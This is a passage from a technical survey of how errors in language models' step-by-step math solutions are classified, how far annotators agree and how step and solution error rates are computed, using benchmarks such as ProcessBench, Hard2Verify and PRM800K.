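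Li and colleagues had GPT-4o write each error to fit a specified subtype, then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the result was plausible and matched that subtype. Gemini accepted 92.7% of the solutions. Three volunteers checked a tenth of the data and agreed with Gemini 93.3% of the time on average. But confirming that a proposed label fits is easier than choosing one of twenty, so these figures don't show that graders could sort naturally occurring errors this finely.

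Checkers' strengths do differ by subtype. On a score where random guessing gets 50, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 62.4 on transformation inconsistencies and 87.0 on integration unsoundness. Misread problems may be harder to spot, but the position of the first error could also explain the gap. On average, the first wrong step falls between steps one and two in the transformation category and around step seven in the integration category. An early error also leaves more later steps to label, and the transformation solutions have about twice as many wrong steps.

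Trojan-Bench(H) mixes error type with severity. It defines computational slips as very minor mistakes that don't affect the argument as a whole, so a miscalculation that ruins a proof doesn't clearly fit any type. "Logical gap" is the broadest type, and the paper describes it as an umbrella for many unjustified claims. It accounts for 27 of the 77 proofs, but only because the researchers planted it most often, since they found it easy to control and spot.

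Moving the boundary between error types can also change an experiment's conclusion. *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (2026) sorts errors in proofs into "logical errors" (skipped computations, missing edge cases and unsupported inferences) and "hallucinations" (unsupported assumptions and misread problems). General instructions to reason step by step reduced logical errors somewhat but increased hallucinations. *ProcessBench*'s guidelines treat an unwarranted assumption as a logical error, so under them some of these hallucinations would count as logical errors and part of the trade-off would disappear.

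### Where the types blur

In the cosine example from *ProcessBench*, the solver uses the false rule cos *θ* = cos(180° − *θ*) to turn cos 208° into cos(−28°). This mistake fits three of the error types in the guidelines: mathematical errors, which include incorrect "formula applications"; logical errors, which include invalid deductions; and conceptual errors, which include misapplied mathematical concepts. Zheng and colleagues didn't ask annotators to record a type, citing the "intractability of intentional categorization". The overlap does little harm in their benchmark because the types only need to help annotators recognise that a step is wrong.

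PARC has only two types of error to separate, but its instructions conflict on this same step. The prompt o1-preview followed to label the data gives "wrong formula application" as an example of a mathematical error, but also limits mathematical errors to steps with an error in calculation. The cosine step is therefore a mathematical error under the first instruction but not under the second, because it subtracts 208 from 180 correctly.

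The reference labels contain 321 mathematical errors and 443 logical inconsistencies. Other models tested against these labels often confused the two types, so Mukherjee and colleagues merged them for scoring. A model therefore gets credit for recognising a native error even if it gives the wrong type. Dong and colleagues also put calculation and derivation errors in a single class, because their system responds to both the same way.

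Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, distinguish calculation errors, where the solver carries out a procedure incorrectly, from logical fallacies, where the procedure itself is invalid. In their example, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. A solver who adds 48 and 24 and gets 62 has made a calculation error. One who argues that the two-month total must halve because sales halved in May has committed a logical fallacy.

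By this rule the cosine step is a logical fallacy, because the solver correctly applies an invalid formula. But the rule works only when the solution shows the procedure the solver followed. If a solver just writes (*x* + 3)² = *x*² + 9, we can't tell whether they forgot the middle term while expanding the bracket or believe that squaring always distributes over addition.

A step can also have more than one fault. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier group the criteria that researchers apply to steps under factuality, validity, coherence and utility. A step that starts from a false fact and draws an invalid conclusion from it fails on both factuality and validity, so labeling it with a single error type leaves out one of the faults.

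### Two types for the same false factorisation

Step 3 of the greatest-common-factor solution claims that 200,000 = 2⁵·10⁴ = 2⁹·5⁴. This is arguably a calculation error, because the claim is an equation between particular numbers, which anyone can disprove by multiplying it out. Taking out powers of ten is also a sound way to factorise 200,000, and the correct result, 2·10⁵, looks much like what the solver wrote.

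The error could be called an invented fact because the step shows no method. It opens with "I know that" and states the factorisation as already known, and the solution later uses the factorisation as if the problem had supplied it. On this view, the error is not a miscalculation, because the text contains no calculation of the first equality.

Both arguments are reasonable, so a dataset needs a rule that leads every annotator to the same answer. One option is to ask the following questions in order and stop at the first one that determines the error type. The questions apply to errors that the step introduces, not to errors inherited from earlier steps.

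1. Does the step contradict or misquote the problem? If so, it is a **misread problem**.
2. Does it misstate a general rule, or use one whose conditions don't hold? If so, it is a **misapplied theorem**.
3. Does it contain a false equation or a wrong result of an operation? If so, it is a **calculation error**.
4. Does it rely, without argument, on a fact or condition that is neither given nor true? If so, it is an **invented fact or constraint**.
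5. Could someone repair the step only by adding text? If so, it has a **missing case or justification**. If not, it is an **invalid inference**.

Step 3 quotes 200,000 correctly and states no general rule, but its first equation is false, so it is a calculation error. The cosine step misstates a general rule, so it is a misapplied theorem. The last question distinguishes two of the rectangle examples. Adding the argument with (*x* − 5)² would complete the step that gives 25 as the largest area, but no addition would make the step that gives 24 correct.

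The order matters most for questions 3 and 4. If the question about invented facts came first, step 3 would count as an invented fact, and so would 5 × 5 = 20 or almost any other false equation with no working shown. When the calculation question comes first, the errors classified as invented facts are mainly claims that aren't equations, such as "481 is prime" (it is 13 × 37).

Other orders are possible. A researcher studying what models remember might put invented facts first and accept the extra arithmetic. PARC checks for calculation errors before logical ones. A dataset can also record every type that applies, so that the order matters only when an analysis needs one type per step.

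### Omissions

If a proof omits a necessary case, the grader has no sentence about that case to mark. In *Hard2Verify*, annotators instead mark the claim that needed the missing case, which is either the proof's conclusion or the step that states an incomplete intermediate result. They also mark any later steps that depend on that result.

The instructions illustrate this with a proof about all real numbers that has one case for positive numbers and another for negative numbers. The argument for the first case covers only positive whole numbers. Written out in six steps, it might look like this:

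| Step | Content | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Consider positive and negative numbers separately | correct |
| 2 | The claim holds for 1, 2, 3 and so on | correct |
| 3 | So it holds for all positive numbers | wrong |
| 4 | A valid argument for any negative number | correct |
| 5 | So it holds for all negative numbers | correct |
| 6 | So it holds for all real numbers | wrong |

Step 3 is wrong because it claims more than step 2 proved, and step 6 is wrong because it relies on step 3. The two cases also leave out zero, which the instructions don't mention, so step 6 would still be wrong even if the solver repaired step 3. An annotator should record both reasons, or a solver who fixes only step 3 will think the proof is complete.

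Step 1 is not marked as the error, because it only states a plan. If it had included the false claim that every real number is either positive or negative, the annotator should have marked it. A tutor might still prefer to point to step 1, since the solver needs to add a third case there. An optional field would let the annotator record where the missing text belongs without changing the label.

Real omissions can be much harder to see. In one solution in *Hard2Verify*, Claude Sonnet 4 splits a number into a whole number *m* and a remainder *β*, and argues from the case where *m* is odd. The annotators pointed out that the step ignores the case where *m* is even and *β* is between 0 and 1/3. They also objected that it uses Weyl's equidistribution theorem, which describes how the multiples of an irrational number spread out between whole numbers, without giving the estimate it needs. The step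 is therefore missing both a case and a justification, but a checker built on ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepted it.

The same checker accepted a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro claims a general result after proving it for only one input. The annotators noted that the equality holds only for that input, so adding more cases wouldn't help. Under the order above, the step is an invalid inference, even though it resembles an omission.

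A missing assumption can be as serious as a missing case. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which compares human and model grading of university-level proofs, includes a problem about the dual of a plane graph, a second graph built from the regions of the first. The correspondence between the two holds only if the original graph is connected. A human expert gave half marks to proofs that didn't state this assumption, but the model graders didn't penalise the omission properly. A grader following *Hard2Verify*'s rule would flag the step that states the correspondence, because that claim fails without the assumption.

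Other schemes avoid assigning the omission to a step. PARC's labelling prompt has a "missing steps" category for whole solutions, for example when a solver never states the final value. Golovneva and colleagues compare the solution with a reference solution. For each reference step, a program finds the most similar step in the model's solution, measured by cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. It then converts the result to a scale from 0 to 1:

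alignment = (1 + highest cosine similarity) / 2.

The solution's score is the lowest alignment of any reference step. If the best similarities for three reference steps are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the alignments are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.55, and the score is 0.55. The step with the lowest alignment is the part of the reference that seems to be missing. But a correct solution that uses a different method may also have nothing similar to that step, so a low score is only a reason to look more closely.

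### When a gap is only brevity

Every written proof leaves something out. *ProcessBench* counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. *Trojan-Bench(H)* is stricter, because its "incomplete justification" type covers proofs that are technically correct but don't explain every condition. A grader using a standard between these two needs a way to decide whether a particular gap is an error.

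*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) includes a prompt for a model that referees mathematical papers. The model must try to fill a gap using the paper and standard knowledge at the problem's level before reporting it. It should look for false claims that the proof depends on, misapplied results and invalid logic, but not demand that every step be spelled out. A solver may leave certain routine facts unproved unless they are the crux of the main result.

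That last condition means the same sentence can be acceptable in one solution and a gap in another. "For a fixed perimeter, the square has the largest area" is a reasonable fact to quote in a longer problem about fencing. But if the task is to prove that fact about rectangles, quoting it assumes the conclusion. The annotation guidelines for *AdvancedMathBench* similarly class an unjustified implication as a fatal error if it is essential to the argument.

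*Hard2Verify* calls arguments such as "the other case is similar" "hand-wavy" but doesn't reject them automatically. Annotators must verify that the earlier result's assumptions hold in the new case and that the same computation works there. For example, suppose a solver has shown that if *a* < *b* and *c* is positive, then *ac* < *bc*. The solver could say that the proof for a different positive number is similar, but saying so for negative *c* would be an error, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality.

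A grader strong enough to prove the whole theorem could fill every gap in a solution and conclude that the solver omitted nothing important. The grader should therefore judge each gap by whether the intended reader could fill it. A gap is acceptable brevity if that reader could fill it in a line or two with standard facts and no new idea. It is an error if filling it takes a new argument, if the omitted claim is what the problem asks for, or if the attempt to fill it fails.

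### Invented facts

The term "hallucination", which researchers often use for invented facts, covers several different faults. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) distinguishes "citation fabrication" from "premise smuggling", in which a proof relies on a claim inserted without justification. In an audit of eight proofs by one "Flash" model, premise smuggling accounted for every failure. The sample is too small to show how common premise smuggling is, but it suggests that checking references alone would miss an important source of error.

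In a formal proof, a program can detect unsupported claims. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses a system in which every inference must start from a premise, a hypothesis currently in force, or something the proof has already derived. If a model uses any other formula, the program reports an error, even if the formula is true.

Invented theorem names are also easy to detect in a formal language, though a name the checker doesn't recognize isn't always invented. *MA-ProofBench* (2026) finds that models writing proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, guess names that fit the conventions of its mathematical library, Mathlib, but don't exist there. In other failed proofs, the theorem is real, but the model hasn't opened the part of the library that contains it. A grader therefore has to search the library for the theorem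 before classifying the error.

Ordinary prose has no such list of permitted claims. Under the prompt in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, the referee is to compare a cited theorem's source with what the proof uses and name the exact mismatch. In the order above, a nonexistent result would be an invented fact, and a real result that the solver has overgeneralised would be a misapplied theorem. A true fact from outside the problem isn't invented, although the solver may still need to justify it.

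None of these checks shows why a model wrote a false statement. The model may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it but made a mistake in this solution. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, try to distinguish these two cases by asking the model about the fact on its own. For example, if a model treats 481 as prime in a solution, the test would be to ask it separately whether 481 is prime.

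They sampled 2,500 problems and tested two versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, one of them a reasoning model. A much larger Qwen model acted as the judge:

1. The small model solves a problem, and the judge decides whether its final answer is right. Correct answers go no further.
2. For a wrong answer, the judge finds the faulty step and classifies it as either a conflict with the context or a factual error.
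3. For a factual error, the judge rewrites the fact as a standalone question, and the small model answers it without seeing its earlier reasoning.
4. If the answer is still wrong, the error counts as a knowledge gap. If it is right, the error is a "context-sensitive factual hallucination", meaning that the model knew the fact but got it wrong in context.

Nearly 70% of the errors were context-sensitive. Knowledge gaps were rarer in the reasoning model, but many context-sensitive errors remained. Hu and colleagues conclude that surrounding reasoning often leads a model to misstate facts it can otherwise state correctly. They then trained models to favour steps that agree with the models' other attempts at the same problem, which improved results on mathematics and hallucination tests by 1.8% over a baseline.

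The figure of nearly 70% covers only solutions with wrong answers. The judge had to put every faulty step into one of two classes, even a calculation slip or a missing case, so the figure isn't limited to invented facts in the sense used here. The judge also located the errors and wrote the questions, and a question that isolates the difficulty may be easier than the original step.

Chance alone could also produce a figure like this. Suppose a model gets a certain fact right 70% of the time, with or without a long solution in its context. When it gets the fact wrong in a solution, it will still answer a separate question about that fact correctly 70% of the time. The test would then attribute 70% of these errors to the context, which had no effect. Hu and colleagues report further experiments that support their explanation, but a single question can't show whether the context caused a particular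 error.

A grader can make the test more reliable by having the model answer the standalone question ten times and rewrite the faulty step ten times from the same preceding text. If the model is right nine times on the standalone question but only three times in context, that would suggest that the context is misleading it. Seven out of ten on both would suggest that it knows the fact only unreliably, and one out of ten on both would suggest that it probably doesn't know it. The step is wrong in all three cases, so this result belongs in a separate field for the cause and shouldn't change the error type.

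## Measuring whether annotators agree

Two careful annotators can follow the same instructions and still label a solution differently. If people disagree about a fifth of the first errors in a benchmark, a checker that gets a fifth of them wrong may be no worse than a person. Agreement figures therefore help readers interpret every score in the earlier sections.

### Existence, position and type

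Suppose annotators A and B each look for the first wrong step in ten solutions.

| Solution | A's first wrong step | B's first wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | none | none |
| 5 | none | 6 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 5 |
| 9 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 | 7 |

The annotators agree on whether an error exists in nine of the ten solutions, but on the exact result in only six. If choices one step apart also count as a match, they agree on eight. Their error types can be compared only for solutions 6 and 7, the only ones where they marked the same step.

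Requiring the same exact position is the harsher standard because it treats choices one step apart as a complete disagreement. In solution 8, A may have marked a false equation and B the next step, which draws a false conclusion from it. They could have noticed the same mistake, unlike in solution 10, where their choices are five steps apart. But counting neighbouring steps as a match is lenient when solutions are short. Two people who choose at random from five steps pick the same one 20% of the time and are within one step of each other 52% of the time. With twenty steps, the figures are 5% and 14.5%.

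### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement is the share of items that annotators label identically. Cohen's kappa adjusts it for the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the raw agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. To find *p*ₑ, we multiply the share of items that A gave each label by the share that B gave it, then add up the products. A found errors in 50% of the solutions and B in 60%, so for whether a solution contains an error, *p*ₑ is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. Since *p*ₒ is 0.9, κ is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. For the exact result, *p*ₒ is 0.6 and *p*ₑ is 0.25, so κ is only 0.47.

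A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) follows the usual reading that values above 0.6 are acceptable and values above 0.8 are strong. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both work with more than two annotators, and alpha also works when some annotators skip items.

Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement if nearly all items have the same label, as in long traces with few wrong steps. Suppose two annotators each mark 3 of 100 steps as wrong, with only one step in common. They agree on 96% of steps, but *p*ₑ is 0.942, so κ is 0.31. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) reports an extreme case in which two annotators agreed 98.99% of the time on whether a rare tag applied, but kappa was nearly zero.

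*Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) therefore recommends reporting kappa together with raw agreement and a measure that resists this effect, such as Gwet's AC1. For the 100 steps, AC1 would be 0.96. That is misleadingly high for step labels, because the annotators agreed on only one of the five steps that either of them marked. Reporting this overlap directly would be clearer than reporting any of the coefficients.

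### Agreement in *ProcessBench*

Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematical training, who had to pass an examination and complete a tutorial. Three annotators looked for the earliest error in each solution. If they didn't all give the same answer, a fourth joined, and then a fifth if needed, until three agreed. If no three of the five agreed, the researchers discarded the solution. They discarded about 30% of solutions, nearly all for this reason.

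The table shows how many annotators it took to get three matching answers for the solutions that remained.

| Problems | Flawed: three / four / five | Error-free: three / four / five |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% / 21.3% / 12.1% | 95.9% / 3.6% / 0.5% |
| MATH | 59.4% / 24.4% / 16.2% | 91.9% / 4.7% / 3.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% / 24.1% / 23.1% | 85.0% / 9.1% / 5.9% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% / 25.6% / 26.6% | 80.1% / 13.7% / 6.2% |

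Annotators agree less as problems get harder, and they agree much less on flawed solutions than on error-free ones. Part of the gap for flawed solutions arises because annotators can call a solution error-free in only one way but can place an error at any of several steps. The published figures don't separate disagreements about whether an error exists from disagreements about where it is.

These percentages also leave out the discarded solutions, so agreement on everything the annotators saw was lower. The first three annotators agreed on about 66% of the 3,400 solutions in the benchmark. If those 3,400 are 70% of the total, the first three agreed on about 46% of all solutions.

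The 30% discard rate suggests that some solutions were much more contentious than others, since random slips can't easily explain it. If every annotator had a 77% chance of giving the majority answer on every solution, the first three would agree 46% of the time, but only about 8% of solutions would fail to get three matching answers from five people.

The benchmark therefore leaves out the most disputed cases. These are probably hard for checkers too, so scores on *ProcessBench* are likely higher than they would be on an unfiltered sample. Discarding these cases may also have lowered the share of correct answers with flawed working, since annotators found it harder to agree on flawed solutions.

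### Screening and review in other datasets

For PRM800K, OpenAI screened prospective labellers with 30 questions and required 75% correct, which means at least 23 right. With only 30 questions, someone who would get 65% right in the long run still passes about 12% of the time, and someone who would get 80% right fails about 24% of the time. It is therefore worth continuing to check labellers' work during the project.

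Zeng and colleagues had two annotators label each item in MR-GSM8K, and a supervisor settled disagreements. Half the items then went through a second check, and the researchers inspected about a tenth themselves. The paper reports neither kappa nor alpha, although two labels per item would be enough to calculate kappa.

*Hard2Verify* used 52 annotators, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. After one person labelled a solution, it went through three rounds of review. This process took about two and a half hours per solution and probably caught many mistakes, but a reviewer who can see an earlier label isn't judging independently. *Hard2Verify* doesn't report how often its annotators would have agreed without seeing each other's work.

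It takes less work to have two people grade only part of the data. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), two experts independently graded more than 40% of the solutions on a 0–7 scale. They had calibrated their standards on 108 solutions beforehand and resolved later differences by discussion.

### Published values of kappa and alpha

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) measured agreement on where the first error occurred. At least three annotators without special expertise checked each of 1,200 solutions to four kinds of simple task, such as sorting words alphabetically.

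Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, collected five judgements of each step in REVEAL, a dataset of answers to general-knowledge and estimation questions. *MathDebugger* (2025) covers errors and error types in mathematical questions and answers.

| Source | What annotators judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Tyen and colleagues | First wrong step in a simple task | α = 0.98 to 1.00 |
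| *MathDebugger* | Correctness, items based on GSM8K | κ at least 0.87 |
| *MathDebugger* | Correctness, items based on MATH | κ at least 0.72 |
| *MathDebugger* | Type of error in an answer | κ = 0.70 to 0.91 |
| *MathDebugger* | Type of error in a question | κ = 0.69 to 0.88 |
| Jacovi and colleagues | Whether a source supports a step | α = 0.49 |
| Jacovi and colleagues | Whether a step follows logically | α = 0.46 |

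The near-perfect values in the first row show that people can agree on the exact position of a mistake when the rules leave little to interpret. Tyen and colleagues chose tasks with unambiguous mistakes, unlike most gaps in Olympiad proofs. In their printed example, the model drops the word "hypochlorite" from an alphabetical list, and anyone who compares the two lists can see at which step it disappears.

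Agreement on error type is high in *MathDebugger* partly because the paper uses only four types for questions and three for answers (logic, computing and expression). Annotators using a finer taxonomy would probably agree less often because they would have more boundaries to dispute.

None of these coefficients measures agreement on the exact position of the first error in hard mathematics. The *ProcessBench* figures are the best guide to that, although they aren't corrected for chance.

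### Why annotators disagree

Jacovi and colleagues set aside 18% of answers because each contained a step on which no three of the five annotators agreed. They then looked for the causes of each dispute, allowing a step to have more than one. Among 52 disputed logical steps, 42% involved a calculation or a unit, 31% an unclear reference or standard, 29% an invalid inference in an earlier step, and 23% a question of relevance.

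Better instructions could prevent some of these disputes. A rule for inherited errors would settle many disagreements about steps that follow an invalid inference, and a separate tag for redundancy would remove most arguments about relevance. Jacovi and colleagues also suggest recruiting annotators who know the subject.

Annotators sometimes disagree because one of them overlooked an error. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) found that this was often the reason when graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants disagreed. Discussion can easily resolve these disagreements, because the person who missed the error will usually accept it once someone points it out.

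Differences in strictness are harder to resolve because both annotators see the same gap but disagree about whether it matters. In the same study, a language model often identified mistakes correctly but graded them more harshly than the assistants did, probably because whether an error is major or minor is partly subjective.

An annotator's own confidence doesn't measure agreement. Judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) labelled whole proofs as correct or incorrect and could mark a verdict as uncertain. They did so for under 3% of proofs, far below the 30% discard rate in *ProcessBench*. The tasks differ, but a judge who overlooks an error also has no reason to feel uncertain.

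### What reference solutions do to graders

The annotators for *ProcessBench* didn't have to solve the problems, but they hesitated when they were unsure of the right approach, which made them slower and less accurate. So Zheng and colleagues gave them the reference solutions, but still told them to check each step of the model's work.

References can help models too. *RefGrader* (2025) reports that models grade proofs substantially better when they work through several stages with a set of reference solutions than when they grade in a single pass. The extra stages may account for some of the improvement.

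A reference solution can also mislead annotators. They may reject a valid proof because it differs from the reference, so the instructions for *Hard2Verify* point out that the reference is only one possible approach. References may also contain mistakes, and the manual for MR-GSM8K warns annotators that some references have a correct final answer but faulty working. If two annotators trust the same faulty reference, they will agree with each other and both be wrong. High agreement is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy when all the annotators have read the same reference.

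Notes written by a model could have a similar effect. *The Open Proof Corpus* began showing judges a summary by o4-mini after they had graded several hundred proofs. How often the judges agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts did not change significantly afterward. That is reassuring, though comparing the same proofs with and without summaries would be a stronger test.

### Model annotators compared with people

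In the study of proof-based courses, graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants agreed with each other on the quality of a solution 86.7% of the time. The model agreed with the graduates 67.3% of the time and with the undergraduates 62.7%. It graded mistakes more harshly than the assistants did and penalised skipped steps that the course allowed. On one part of a problem that built on earlier parts, the assistants agreed with each other 93.3% of the time and with the model only 33.3%.

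*Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) reports a more favourable result for models. Two experts graded 65 answers, then resolved their differences to produce agreed grades. The best models' grades correlated with the agreed grades at least as well as the experts' initial grades correlated with each other. This comparison gives the models an advantage, because their grades were compared with the agreed grades rather than with one expert's initial grades.

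If each expert's grade is the true grade plus independent error, and the two experts' grades correlate at 0.81, then each expert's grades correlate with the true grades at 0.9, the square root of 0.81. A model whose grades correlate with the true grades at 0.85 would look better than the experts if that figure were compared with 0.81, although it is worse than either of them.

Kappa also shows more clearly how the checkers in *Hard2Verify* perform. The table gives kappa values calculated from the published accuracies on 1,080 correct and 780 incorrect steps.

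| Checker | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Raw agreement with people | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 87.8% | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 84.1% | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 74.9% | 0.44 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 63.0% | 0.14 |

GPT-4.1's raw agreement is 63%, only 5 points above the 58% that a checker would reach by calling every step correct. GPT-5's kappa of 0.74 is good by the usual standard. The benchmark has no agreement figure for independent annotators, so we don't know whether a second person would have done better. The annotators could also use language models as aids, which may have brought their labels closer to those of the models under test.

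Newer models still differ from experts on harder material. In *AdvancedMathBench*, GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid proofs and rejected 95 valid ones. It rejected most of those valid proofs because it was too strict. These mistakes correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.5. Most of the wrongly accepted proofs contained reasoning errors, such as unjustified leaps, so adjusting the model's overall strictness would reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other.

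Training on expert labels can narrow the gap. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs. They had it accept a proof only if eight separate checks all passed. On 94 unseen proofs, it accepted 79.4% of the valid ones and rejected 85.0% of the invalid ones, compared with 63.2% and 80.0% for GPT-5.5. Part of the advantage may come from learning how strict these particular experts were.

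People sometimes review a model's labels instead of making their own. Yang and colleagues reviewed o1's labels this way for *Beyond the First Error*, and PARC used the same method to check o1-preview's labels. A label from o1 counted as accurate only if the reviewer found both the label and its explanation reasonable. Reviewers can easily catch a bad explanation this way, but they may accept a plausible one without looking for an error that the model missed.

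Models can also grade explanations of errors. GPT-4 matched experts on 82% of the explanations in MR-GSM8K, but was too lenient. It accepted 139 explanations from a Llama model the researchers had trained for the task, while experts accepted 99. In *AdvancedMathBench*, a newer model that could see the experts' analysis matched human assessments 96.7% of the time. Comparing an explanation with an expert's notes is much easier than finding the error, so this figure doesn't show that the model could replace the experts.

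A fairer test would have two people and a model label the same solutions without seeing one another's answers, then compare each pair's labels. The same procedure would work for re-annotating part of a published benchmark. The sample has to be reasonably large. With 100 solutions and 80% raw agreement, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 87%, so a difference of a few points between a model and a person could easily be due to chance.

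## Computing error rates from step labels

The same step labels can produce very different error rates, depending on which steps go into the numerator and denominator and how the dataset builder chose the solutions.

### Three rates

The step error rate is the number of wrong steps divided by the number of labelled steps. The solution error rate is the share of solutions with at least one wrong step, which matters more to someone who needs the whole argument to be correct.

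The first-error hazard is the chance that a solution goes wrong at a particular step if everything before that step was right. For step *k*,

*h*ₖ = first errors at step *k* / solutions that reach step *k* without an error.

This shows where in a solution the risk of error is highest. The table uses 100 invented solutions, some of which finish correctly after two or three steps.

| Step | Solutions that reach it without an error | First errors | Hazard |
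|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 2 | 90 | 9 | 10% |
| 3 | 60 | 9 | 15% |
| 4 | 40 | 8 | 20% |

The number of first errors falls slightly, but the hazard doubles because fewer solutions reach the later steps. Zheng and colleagues' finding in *ProcessBench* that many first errors come in the first few steps should therefore be read with caution. Only 3.4% of the flawed grade-school solutions have ten or more steps, so few first errors could have come that late. A rising hazard can also be misleading, because harder problems tend to need longer solutions. The hazard at step 10 may be high only because easy problems rarely have a tenth step.

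To find the chance that a solution with *N* steps has no errors, we multiply the chances of getting through each step:

(1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)…(1 − *h*_N).

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same product to AI agents on long tasks. If every step has a 1% risk of error, the chance of an error-free run drops below one half at 69 steps. In the table, the product is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.55, so about 45% of four-step solutions would contain an error if the hazards were the same for all solutions. The actual solution error rate is 36%, because many solutions have fewer than four steps.

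### One solution, four step error rates

The greatest-common-factor solution has 16 steps. Step 3 introduces an error, steps 15 and 16 inherit it, and the other 13 are correct, counting the two neutral steps as correct.

| Rule | Wrong steps | Labelled steps | Step error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first error | 1 | 3 | 33% |
| Only native errors are wrong | 1 | 16 | 6% |
| Native and inherited errors are wrong | 3 | 16 | 19% |
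| Everything from the first error on is wrong | 14 | 16 | 88% |

The solution error rate is 1 of 1 under all four rules. The hazard is also the same under all four. It is 0 at steps 1 and 2, 1 at step 3, and undefined after that. Both measures depend only on the position of the first error, so they are easier to compare across datasets with different rules for later steps.

The 33% in the first row is a hazard, the probability that a step is wrong given that no earlier step was wrong. When labelling stops at the first error, no labelled step follows a mistake, so dividing wrong steps by labelled steps gives the average hazard, weighted by how many solutions reached each step. For the 100 invented solutions, the average is 36/290, or 12.4%. It isn't comparable with a step error rate from solutions labelled to the end.

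Counting steps only up to and including the first error can raise or lower the error rate. In the greatest-common-factor solution, it raises the rate from 19% to 33%, because only two of the thirteen later steps are wrong. It has the opposite effect in *SHARP*, a dataset of solutions by two 7-billion-parameter models in which a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, marked the errors. In the full solutions to GSM8K problems, 28.7% of steps are wrong, compared with 15.5% when each solution is cut after its first error. These rates and the published step counts imply that nearly half of the steps after a first error are wrong, which is why cutting them lowers the rate.

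When errors are rare and don't spread much, the overall step error rate is only slightly higher than the rate after a correct step. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), models lost track of the state of a problem in 3.1% of steps that followed a correct step and 8.9% of steps that followed a wrong one. If those rates held throughout a long solution, the overall step error rate would be about 3.3%.

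### Three figures from *Hard2Verify*

Annotators for *Hard2Verify* labelled every step of 200 solutions and counted a step as wrong if it inherited an error from an earlier one. They marked 780 of the 1,860 steps wrong, a step error rate of 42%.

The number of flawed solutions can be derived from two accuracies in the paper. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 97.62% of the error-free solutions, and GPT-5 rejected 93.67% of the flawed ones. With 200 solutions in total, both percentages fit only if 42 were error-free (41 accepted) and 158 were flawed (148 rejected). The solution error rate is therefore 79%.

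Each flawed solution has one first error, so first errors make up 158 of the 1,860 steps, or 8.5%. The average flawed solution has about five wrong steps. The labels show only that the share of steps with a native error is between 8.5% and 42%.

The average hazard is the risk that a solution that is correct so far goes wrong at its next step, so its denominator leaves out every step after the first error. There are 158 first errors and 1,080 correct steps, some of which may follow an error, so the denominator is at most 1,080 + 158 = 1,238. The hazard is therefore at least 158/1,238, or 12.8%. The 42% and 8.5% figures don't measure this risk, because the 42% includes steps that are wrong because of an earlier mistake, and the denominator of the 8.5% includes steps that come after the solution has already failed.

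The average solution has 9.3 steps. For each figure, the table shows what share of solutions would contain an error if that figure were the risk of error at every step.

| Figure used as the risk per step | Solutions expected to contain an error |
|---|---|
| Step error rate, 42% | 99% |
| First errors as a share of all steps, 8.5% | 56% |
| Lowest possible average hazard, 12.8% | 72% |
| Actual share | 79% |

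A constant risk of about 15.5% would give the actual share. This is only a rough estimate, because solutions differ in length and difficulty.

The step error rate also hides differences between the models. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only four of its 72 solutions were free of errors, so its solution error rate was 94%. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro together had errors in 90 of 128 solutions (70%). They had similar shares of correct steps, but GPT-5 had a clearer lead in error-free solutions. This can happen when one model's wrong steps are concentrated in fewer solutions.

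The pooled error rate, which divides all wrong steps by all steps, describes the text as a whole but gives long solutions more weight. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 36% of the solutions in *Hard2Verify* but 46% of the steps, so the overall error rate of 42% gives its solutions more weight than the others. To describe the typical solution, one can calculate a rate for each solution and average them. If one solution has two wrong steps out of four and another has one out of sixteen, the pooled rate is 3/20, or 15%, while the average of the two rates is 28%.

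### Why PRM800K's percentages seem to conflict

Lightman and colleagues report these figures for the two phases of PRM800K:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions that end correctly | 85.1% | 13.2% | 14.2% |
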